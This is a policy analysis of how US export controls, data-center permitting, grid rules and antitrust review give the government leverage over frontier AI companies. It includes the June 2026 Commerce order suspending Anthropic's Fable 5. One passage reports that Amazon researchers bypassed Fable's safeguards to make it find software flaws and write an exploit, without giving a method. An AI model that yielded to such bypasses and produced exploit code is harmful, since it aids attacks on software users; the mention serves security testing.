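In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. In July 2026, a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule and would concentrate on other rules, according to Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

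Commerce formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in an interim rule that took effect the same day. The table combines that rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), with the country rules Commerce issued earlier that year.

| Destination | Does an advanced AI chip need a license? |
|---|---|
| Most of Europe, Japan and other close allies | Generally no |
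| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia and others in Commerce's restricted groups | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Yes, except for the UAE government and ten approved companies |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Yes, except for qualifying US-headquartered companies, whose suppliers must report the shipments |

Two further restrictions apply worldwide. A company with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule in May. Since November, an exporter has needed a license if it knows that a data center will rent "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Commerce set the threshold at 12 million units of its own performance measure. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100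 chips, a 2022 model, and is a small part of the computing power in a modern AI data center.

The November rule also removed the control on model weights. No general rule now requires a license before a foreigner can use an American AI model, but Commerce imposed that requirement on Anthropic by letter in June. The public can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027, so its details may still change.

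In January 2026, Commerce began reviewing license applications to export some chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the text filed with the Federal Register, a supplier can send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. It must also show that American customers will not face shortages and that the order will not take factory capacity from them. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from renting the chips remotely.

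### What Nvidia paid

The government has already traded licenses for money. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 officials told the company that the H20 now needed a license, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. The government began issuing them in August, after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. Trump told reporters he had first asked for 20%.

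This arrangement had a doubtful legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids the government from charging fees for license applications. Nvidia told investors later in August that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. But Nvidia wanted the licenses, so it had little reason to challenge the payment, and other companies would have struggled to show a court that the deal had injured them.

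In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, this time for a 25% share. The following month he put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, which was a firmer way to collect the money. These chips are made in Taiwan, but the January rule requires them to come to the United States for testing before they go on to China. The government therefore collects the money as an import duty, which avoids the ban on export taxes.

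Nvidia's experience is the clearest evidence that officials will bargain over licenses. Officials imposed a requirement by private notice, let the company take a large loss, and then granted it relief in exchange for a share of revenue. That condition had nothing to do with how anyone used an AI model, so the deal does not show whether officials would demand that an AI company change its usage policy in return for a license.

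### The Gulf approvals

The United States has tied export licenses for the Gulf to investment and foreign policy. In May 2025 it agreed with the UAE on a technology partnership that included a data center of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The data center is part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The UAE had promised two months earlier to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

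Commerce did not approve the chip exports until November 2025, when it allowed up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each for G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*). The approvals came with security and reporting conditions. They came the day after the Saudi crown prince, visiting the White House, raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

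On July 10, 2026, the UAE received much better terms. Its government agencies no longer need licenses for advanced chips, and neither do G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Commerce explained the change in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) by citing the country's investments in the United States and its help during the American military campaign against Iran. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that no other country in the Middle East, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, had the same status.

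Commerce kept some leverage over the two Emirati companies. Their exemption ends on April 6, 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis pointed out that the rule does not define the phrase, so officials can decide later what qualifies.

Leber and colleagues doubt that the bargain was good. They found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its ties to China or Russia. G42 can now buy millions of chips without the conditions attached to earlier shipments, and it is unclear what the United States got in return for giving up that control. They also note that people close to Trump have benefited from Emirati connections. The November rule has since addressed one of their objections, that Chinese companies could rent the exempted chips remotely. Commerce wrote the new limit on Chinese customers as a restriction on how buyers use chips, and approval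 under the UAE rule does not override such restrictions.

A general exemption also makes licenses less useful as a threat. Officials can delay an application from a company they dislike, but they would have to amend a published rule to remove OpenAI or Google from the UAE list. They could do that without advance notice, but the change would be public.

### How exposed each company is

The frontier companies do most of their computing in the United States, and many of their foreign sites are in countries where chips need no license. They do not publish a full breakdown of their capacity by country, so the table uses large projects that they and their partners announced in 2025. War or financing problems may have delayed some of these projects.

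| Company | Announced foreign capacity | License position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026 | Exempt in the UAE |
| xAI | 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, with Humain | Exempt in the UAE, but chips for the Saudi site need licenses |
| Google | About 1 gigawatt in Visakhapatnam, India, besides its existing data centers worldwide | Exempt in the UAE; India requires no license |
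| Anthropic | No large Gulf site of its own is known; it rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Not exempt in the UAE, though all three cloud partners are |

xAI's Saudi project is the most exposed. An advanced Nvidia chip and its share of the servers and cooling use about 2 kilowatts, so the 35,000 chips that Commerce approved for Humain would need about 70 megawatts. Filling a 500-megawatt site would take about 250,000 chips, seven times as many. Humain would need further approvals to finish it, and officials could slow them down if xAI refused a demand. But they would also be punishing Nvidia, which would lose the sales, and Saudi Arabia, whose investment pledges the approvals were meant to encourage.

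OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site was much more exposed before July. If OpenAI had refused a government demand in early 2026, officials could have delayed the licenses for the site, which was due to open that year. Now they would have to remove the company from the list or find another legal reason to stop the shipments. Google is the least exposed to a decision about any one country because it can move work among data centers in many places. It also makes its own AI chips, but the same performance limits apply when it exports them.

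Export licenses affect Anthropic through its partners' overseas data centers. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that its licenses for the UAE covered the equivalent of 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Amazon and Humain planned to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh. None of this capacity is for Anthropic alone, and outsiders do not know how much of it runs Claude. Blocking it would mostly hurt the cloud companies' other customers, and Anthropic could move work to other regions if they had capacity.

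Commerce could also disadvantage one developer less openly, by leaving it off a list like the eight-company one. It gave no reason for leaving Anthropic off that list. The omission may reflect the Pentagon dispute, or Anthropic may not have planned to install its own servers in the UAE. Anthropic can probably still rent servers there from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because Commerce has generally treated the cloud provider, rather than its remote customers, as the user of the chips. Anthropic would be at a disadvantage only if it wanted to build its own site there.

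A company can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Pentagon has no formal role, unlike in ordinary license reviews. Still, the rule gives these officials wide discretion over which companies to admit, and a rejected company would face the same limits on court review as any other license applicant.

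In March 2025, Anthropic itself urged the administration to restrict the H20 chip and to require agreements between governments before other countries could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). Anthropic wanted to prevent smuggling to China, but such agreements would also have given officials more say over where American AI companies could expand abroad.

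### A license requirement for the models

The government can do far more damage by controlling a model than by controlling chips. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered every foreign national, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the shutdown reached every customer. Its older models stayed available.

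The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including rivals' products, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, Commerce restricted two models over abilities that anyone could get elsewhere.

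The letter's legal basis was also weak. Commerce cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using those grounds to require a license for every foreign person worldwide. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department did not yet have it.

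Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it. Willful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The law firm ArentFox Schiff concluded more broadly in *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) that defying Commerce on a subject as sensitive as AI may be too risky for many companies, even when its authority is unclear. But one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

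Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke those commitments or if circumstances changed.

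Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had already been cooperating on testing for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the order. But as with Nvidia, a private notice stopped sales, and the company was able to resume them after agreeing to terms.

The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing. A longer order could do much more harm. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models. If Commerce applied the same terms to all of a developer's models, the developer might have to shut down at home as well until it could verify each user's nationality, and moving its chips to the United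 States would not help.

### Was any license withheld over a refusal?

There is no publicly known case of the government withholding an export license because a frontier AI company refused its demands. The June order is the closest case. Some observers suspected a link to the Pentagon dispute, and Just Security noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion when he posted, while the models were offline, that the Pentagon had expelled Anthropic "forever" and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move," according to Fortune (2026).

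The evidence for a security motive is stronger, though. The order came three days after the models' release and followed a specific report about their safeguards. None of the conditions Lutnick listed required Anthropic to accept the all-lawful-uses term or give up its two restrictions on military use. That same month, the government asked OpenAI, which had a classified contract with the Pentagon, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Although this was a request rather than an order, OpenAI still had to hold back its newest model despite being on good terms with the Pentagon.

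## Energy, federal land and permits for data centers

A frontier AI company that keeps its chips in the United States avoids most export licensing, but it needs land and enormous amounts of electricity there. Federal agencies can help by leasing it a site or shortening its environmental reviews. They would find it harder to stop a data center, because utilities, states and local governments make most of the decisions about whether it gets built.

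### One campus from site to power

The PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio needs more federal decisions than most data centers. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, is developing it on private land and part of a former uranium enrichment plant that the Energy Department controls. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years. It expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to finish in 2032.

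SB Energy needed a lease to use the federal land at the Portsmouth site. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) reports that the lease "helps fast-track development" and that the first phase will use 189 acres. A developer on private land deals with local zoning officials rather than a federal landlord.

A federal lease, permit or loan can also trigger the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions. A private project that needs none of these goes through no federal environmental review, though some states require their own.

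Gas turbines and backup generators need air permits, which state agencies usually issue under federal standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can object to an operating permit for a major source of pollution. A developer that wants to fill a wetland or stream generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, though it can sometimes avoid needing one by redrawing its plans.

Electricity is often the slowest part of building a data center. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts at PORTS-Pike to rely largely on equipment that the utility AEP already has. Later phases need new transmission lines and new power plants, including gas-fired ones. AEP and PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and a dozen other states, must determine which upgrades the campus needs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the terms of interstate transmission. States still decide the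 terms of utilities' power sales to data centers, which companies may sell that power, and where developers may build, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

FERC also reviews proposals for interstate gas pipelines, which new gas plants may need. A commercial reactor normally needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and getting one can take years.

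| Step | Federal decision | State, local or utility decision |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Lease, only if the site is federal | Zoning and building approval |
| Environmental review | Needed if there is a federal lease, permit or large loan | Separate review in some states |
| Air | EPA standards; possible objection to major permits | State or local agency usually issues the permit |
| Water | Army Corps permit to fill wetlands or streams | Discharge permits and water supply |
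| Grid connection | FERC rules for interstate transmission | Utility agreement; state approval of retail terms |
| Gas power | FERC approval of any new interstate pipeline | Approval of the power plant |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission license | Siting and electricity rates |
| Financing | Energy Department loan, if the developer wants one | State and local tax breaks |

Utilities can obstruct a data center project without federal involvement. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) reports that in August the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused the utility ComEd of using its monopoly power to block a data center in Illinois. Microsoft was separately disputing the terms of electric service for its planned data centers in Wisconsin. Both companies took their complaints to FERC, so developers can also turn to a federal agency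 for help against a utility.

### The July 2025 executive order

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an order to speed up data-center construction. It covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, which includes any gigawatt-scale site. Four cabinet secretaries can also designate other projects.

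Trump told agencies to exempt more of these projects from detailed environmental review. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the money alone does not require a review. Officials can also put a project on a public dashboard with a schedule for its permits. Trump instructed the EPA to revise its air and water rules and told the Army to consider a standard nationwide water permit for data centers. But Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* cautioned that many of these changes require new regulations, which take a long time and are likely to attract lawsuits.

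Most of this help applies to large projects in general, so officials could not easily withhold it from one company. They have much more discretion over land and money. The Interior and Energy departments have to consult Commerce about which companies should receive federal sites, so the department that licenses chip exports also has a say in domestic construction. The Pentagon can lease land on military bases, but it would be very unlikely to lease any to a company it had just declared a security risk.

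Commerce also has to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and agreements to buy a project's output. Federal loans can also help an AI company indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity.

Trump also wrote that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that officials passed over for a site could not sue under the order, although it could bring a First Amendment retaliation claim.

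### Data centers on Energy Department land

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for data centers. It wanted to start construction at some of them by the end of that year and have those data centers running by the end of 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*, but progress has been slower.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Status |
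|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (PORTS-Pike) | SB Energy, for OpenAI | About 8 gigawatts of computing | Groundbreaking in March 2026; first capacity in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 gigawatts | Announced in summer 2026; completion in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Open to applicants in 2025 | Not fixed | Request for applications in September 2025 |

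Even projects with the administration's full support need other approvals. Kentucky's utility regulator must approve the power agreement for the Paducah campus, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026). The project planned at Savannah River would start with gas and move to nuclear power. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, stressed that it had not yet awarded a lease there and that the project would need further federal approvals (NNSA, 2026).

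Among frontier AI companies, OpenAI has benefited most clearly. It wrote to the Energy Department in May 2025 to express interest and now has a 20-year agreement for the largest of these sites. Nvidia also benefits because that site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment. The department did not name an AI company as the tenant when it announced the Paducah project.

Companies that lease federal sites do not necessarily get federal money. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Department of Energy expected projects at Idaho National Laboratory to be viable without direct government funding. Much of the land's appeal is its existing infrastructure. Paducah, for example, has transmission lines, water and fiber-optic connections from its decades as an enrichment plant.

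### FERC's rules for large users

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider new rules for connecting data centers and other large users to the grid. The president appoints the commission's members, but on June 18, 2026, they ordered the six regional grid operators under FERC's jurisdiction to defend their own rules or propose better ones, rather than adopting Wright's proposal outright. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the order fell short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

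In its June orders, FERC sought faster studies of new connections, clearer rules on who pays for upgrades, and options for data centers that sit beside their own power plants or can cut their power use when the grid is short of electricity. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out.

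In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). After the November 16 filings, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM had since proposed to study requests from large users and power plants together in a one-year review. Five grid operators have now submitted proposals (Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*).

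Some of the relief is years away. PJM wanted to start its new services for data centers beside power plants in June 2029, but FERC urged it to consider an earlier date, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

Any company that needs a large connection in these regions could benefit, including one in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Federal Power Act prohibits transmission rules that are "unduly discriminatory or preferential". FERC would have trouble justifying a rule against one AI company under that standard, and the company could challenge the rule in a federal appeals court. FERC's connection rules do not apply in most of Texas because the state has its own grid. Anthropic announced plans in 2025 for a data center there.

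### How the administration tried to stop offshore wind

The administration has treated offshore wind farms differently from data centers. In January 2025 Trump halted federal leasing and permits for new wind projects. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the halt in December, and the government dropped its appeal the following June, according to offshoreWIND.biz (2026). Developers had been unable to get permits for almost eleven months before the ruling.

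Officials also stopped wind farms that already had permits. On August 22, 2025, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, an Interior Department agency that leases the seabed, ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a nearly finished project off Rhode Island. The bureau cited national security but did not explain the threat. The delay cost $2.3 million a day, according to PBS's *Judge lifts Trump's halt of nearly complete offshore wind energy project*. The developers also risked losing a specialized ship that was unavailable after December, and the judge took into account that missing such deadlines could end the whole project.

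Judge Royce Lamberth lifted the order on September 22, after 31 days. At $2.3 million a day, that comes to about $71 million. Orsted, the wind farm's Danish co-owner, gave investors a higher estimate of $25 million a week, which included indirect costs at another of its projects. The company was trying to raise $9.5 billion from shareholders at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Orsted Venture Wins Court Ruling to Restart Wind Farm Work*.

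Three months later, on December 22, the Interior Department tried again, suspending all five large offshore wind farms then under construction and citing classified Pentagon reports (Department of the Interior's *The Trump Administration Protects U.S. National Security by Pausing Offshore Wind Leases* (2025)). The government had earlier objected to electromagnetic emissions from a cable at Revolution Wind, a claim Lamberth called the height of "arbitrary and capricious" action in his September ruling. It now argued that the project's turbines could interfere with military radar (E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*).

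All five projects had won preliminary injunctions by February 2, 2026, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026). Sunrise Wind, off New York, was 45% complete and reported losing $2.5 million a day (JURIST, *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress*, 2026). At that rate, it would have lost about $105 million in the 42 days before its injunction.

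After the injunctions, the Justice Department asked a court in October 2026 to send Revolution Wind's approval back to the Interior Department for another review, arguing that the approval violated the law on offshore leasing. WindAction's *Trump Administration asks court to let it re-evaluate Revolution Wind's COP* describes this as the third challenge to the project, which had already begun delivering power. The project was close to its full output of 704 megawatts, according to *Trump administration seeks to rescind approval for Revolution Wind* (Moritz, 2026).

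The administration has done more to prevent new wind farms than to stop existing ones. The number of active US offshore wind projects fell from 45 to 23 in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to gCaptain. Tariffs and canceled port grants contributed to the drop, as did the stop-work orders. Even a developer that expects to win in court has to consider the delays and legal bills before starting a project.

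### How far the comparison applies to data centers

A data center on federal land could face similar treatment. The offshore orders relied on a regulation that lets the government suspend work on its own seabed leases. The Energy Department has no such regulation for Portsmouth, but it is the landlord and may have other ways to interrupt construction under the lease. It could cite classified security concerns, and a judge would probably need weeks to decide whether to believe them.

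A typical data center is on private land, so the federal government has no lease to suspend. Its developer may need a federal water permit, or gas from a new interstate pipeline, but many sites need neither. Revolution Wind could only be built where its foundations were already in the seabed, whereas an AI company can spread its computing over several locations and rent more from cloud providers while a site is delayed.

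The administration's policies on the two industries also differ, since it opposed offshore wind as a whole but wants data centers built quickly. If it stopped one data center on security grounds and kept approving similar ones, a judge would ask what made that site different. An AI company that had just refused a demand could point to the refusal as the reason. Officials could make the motive harder to prove by leaving an application unanswered, and a lawsuit over slow action generally takes longer than one over a stop-work order.

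### Losing help and losing a project

A company that loses federal help can usually still build data centers. If the Energy Department refused it a site, it could buy private land and connect under the same FERC rules as its rivals. It might wait longer for power, but it would probably keep its customers and its existing data centers. The threat is more serious for a project that cannot get power without federal approval.

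A company that accepts federal land gives the government more leverage over it later. OpenAI had little to lose at Portsmouth before it signed its agreement, but it is now counting on 8 gigawatts from the site. The government would also hurt others if it held up the campus, since Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs. Construction should continue for almost four years after Trump's term ends in January 2029, so OpenAI will need the next administration's cooperation as well.

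### What a delay would cost

The Paducah campus shows roughly what a large AI site costs. Its developers plan to spend $100 billion on 1.8 gigawatts of data centers and the power plants and batteries to support them, or about $56 billion per gigawatt. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development* cites a New York Times figure of up to $500 billion for the 8-gigawatt Ohio campus, or up to about $63 billion per gigawatt.

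After spending $7 billion, Sunrise Wind lost $2.5 million a day, or about 13% of that investment a year. To estimate the cost of leaving such an investment idle, the table applies that rate to a one-gigawatt site at the Paducah price.

| Money spent when work stops | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 billion (10%) | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $28 billion (half) | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
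| $56 billion (all) | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |

These figures are rough because they come from wind farms, where developers pay for idle ships during a delay. Data center developers would pay for idle chips, which also lose value as newer ones appear. At the Ohio price, the highest figure would be about $4.1 billion. The stage of construction affects the cost more than the choice of price does. Chips are usually the largest expense and arrive late in construction, so a permit delay before construction costs much less than an order that keeps a finished site from getting power.

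The AI company may not pay most of the cost of a delay. In Ohio, SB Energy will own the data center, and OpenAI will start paying only as capacity becomes available. During a delay, however, OpenAI would lose the use of the computers. OpenAI reported ending 2025 with about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity and annualized revenue of just over $20 billion, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. A six-month delay to one gigawatt could therefore postpone about $5 billion in sales, unless OpenAI found capacity elsewhere. Anthropic, with $131 billion in reserve in October, could absorb a loss of that size, but it might still fall behind a rival whose site opened on time.

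The government is not publicly known to have slowed an AI company's data center because the company refused a demand. Such a delay would be hard to detect, because officials can leave an application pending, as they can with export licenses, and the applicant is often another company, such as a developer or utility.

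## Antitrust enforcement and merger review

Antitrust law can affect an AI company through the firms it depends on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft finance leading AI developers and rent them computers, and all three have faced federal antitrust suits or investigations. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handle those matters and review mergers. Either agency can delay a merger but must persuade a judge to block it.

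### How merger review works

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger or share purchase must notify both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and wait before closing. In 2026, the lowest filing threshold is $133.9 million, and deals above $535.5 million require a filing unless exempt, according to Collins's notes for a Georgetown law course, *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (2026). The agencies decide between themselves which one will take the case.

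According to the FTC, the reviewing agency can let the first waiting period expire or send each company a "second request" for documents and data. If it sends a second request, the companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and waited through a second period.

| Stage | Usual length | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| First waiting period | 30 days | Let the deal go ahead or issue a second request |
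| Answering the second request | 8 to 30 weeks, sometimes longer | Question employees, customers and rivals |
| Final waiting period | 30 days | Close the case, settle or sue |
| Extra time the companies agree to | 1 to 3 months | Finish its review without suing first |

The agencies review thousands of mergers a year but issued only 41 second requests in fiscal year 2025.

If the agency objects, the companies can drop the deal, fight in court or settle, usually by selling part of the business. The FTC approves its own settlements after taking public comments. When the Justice Department settles a merger case it has filed, a judge must find the settlement in the public interest under the Tunney Act of 1974.

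To block a merger, an agency must show that the merger may substantially lessen competition. Agencies usually begin with market shares. Courts generally presume a merger illegal if the combined company would have 30% of the market or more. The agencies' guidelines use an index that adds up the squares of all the companies' shares, so ten companies with 10% each give a score of 1,000. Under the guidelines, the agencies presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points and the total exceeds 1,800. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. A buyer's quarrel with the Pentagon does not affect any of these tests, so an agency with a weak competition case would probably lose even if it hid a political motive.

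### Why delay is a penalty

Significant merger investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 lasted 9.9 months on average, down from 12.3 months in 2025. During an investigation that long, an AI startup's engineers can leave and its models can fall behind, so the buyer may get much less than it agreed to pay for.

Answering a second request is also expensive. When Blockbuster tried to buy a rival video chain in 2005, its outside lawyers spent almost 16,000 hours on the response and sent the FTC the equivalent of more than 1,900 boxes of documents. The FTC still found the response incomplete and said the final waiting period had not begun. Collins, who represented Blockbuster, argues that the agency needs a court order to delay the waiting period. The two sides settled before a judge could decide. An official who wanted to prolong a review could therefore keep finding fault with a company's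 answers, and few deals could wait for a court to rule.

In 2024, companies abandoned 9 of the 17 deals that received a significant investigation, while the antitrust agencies went to court over five. Some of the abandoned deals may well have been illegal, but no judge had to decide whether they were.

### The president's control of the agencies

The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division reports to the attorney general, and the president can fire both. Congress gave FTC commissioners more protection by letting the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit the Supreme Court upheld in 1935.

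Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. His termination letters called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The vote was 6–3, and the majority explicitly overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

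Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC's work falls "well within the heartland of executive power" (quoted in Ballotpedia), but suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would upset the structure of other agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Under the ruling, the president can now fire a commissioner for declining to investigate a company the president dislikes. The ruling does not make merger cases easier to win, because judges still apply the same antitrust law.

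### A lenient settlement for Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Presidential appointees can also help a company by overruling their own staff. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks, a rival maker of wireless networks for large organizations, for $14 billion. The Justice Department sued a year later. Together the companies would have had about 27% of the US market, just under the 30% presumption. But the merger would have raised the concentration index by at least 331 points, to 3,364 or more, well past the guidelines' limits.

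In the *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), Judge P. Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the settlement talks. HPE hired lobbyists with connections in the administration, while the Antitrust Division's lawyers insisted that it sell Juniper's competing business. HPE refused and appealed to the Justice Department's leaders, who settled on June 27, 2025, less than two weeks before trial. HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a business line with about 0.1% of the market, and to license some of Juniper's software code to a competitor. It had also offered to invest more than $70 billion in the United States over five years. The final settlement did not include that investment, and HPE denied any side deal.

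The department then fired two senior antitrust officials, Roger Alford and William Rinner, for what it called insubordination. Alford testified that he later heard the firings were punishment for objecting to the settlement. He had said the department gave some parties "special solicitude" and treated others as "enemies". The division's head, Gail Slater, who had also opposed the deal, resigned in February 2026.

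HPE gave a different account. It said the division had wavered over whether it would settle without a large asset sale, and that the company feared the division's staff were not taking the merger's national security benefits seriously. Intelligence officials, including the CIA director, reportedly supported the company. At a March 2026 hearing, a Justice Department lawyer called the challenge to the settlement a "political diversion" and said the Tunney Act limited the judge to considering the settlement's effect on competition (transcript, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026)).

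Twelve states and the District of Columbia had intervened, and their lawyers uncovered much of this history. Pitts found that HPE had failed to disclose meetings with CIA and Pentagon officials, and that the department had failed to disclose other remedies it considered. He still approved the settlement on August 12, 2026, because the government might otherwise lose at trial or drop the case, leaving the merger with no conditions.

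In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the court had acted under duress after the administration threatened to dismiss the lawsuit. Judge Pitts wrote only that there was a reasonable chance the administration would dismiss it. HPE's law firm, Gibson Dunn, emphasized that he had rejected each of the states' substantive objections. In the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026), legal experts questioned whether the act could still police such deals. The states can still challenge the merger in a separate suit.

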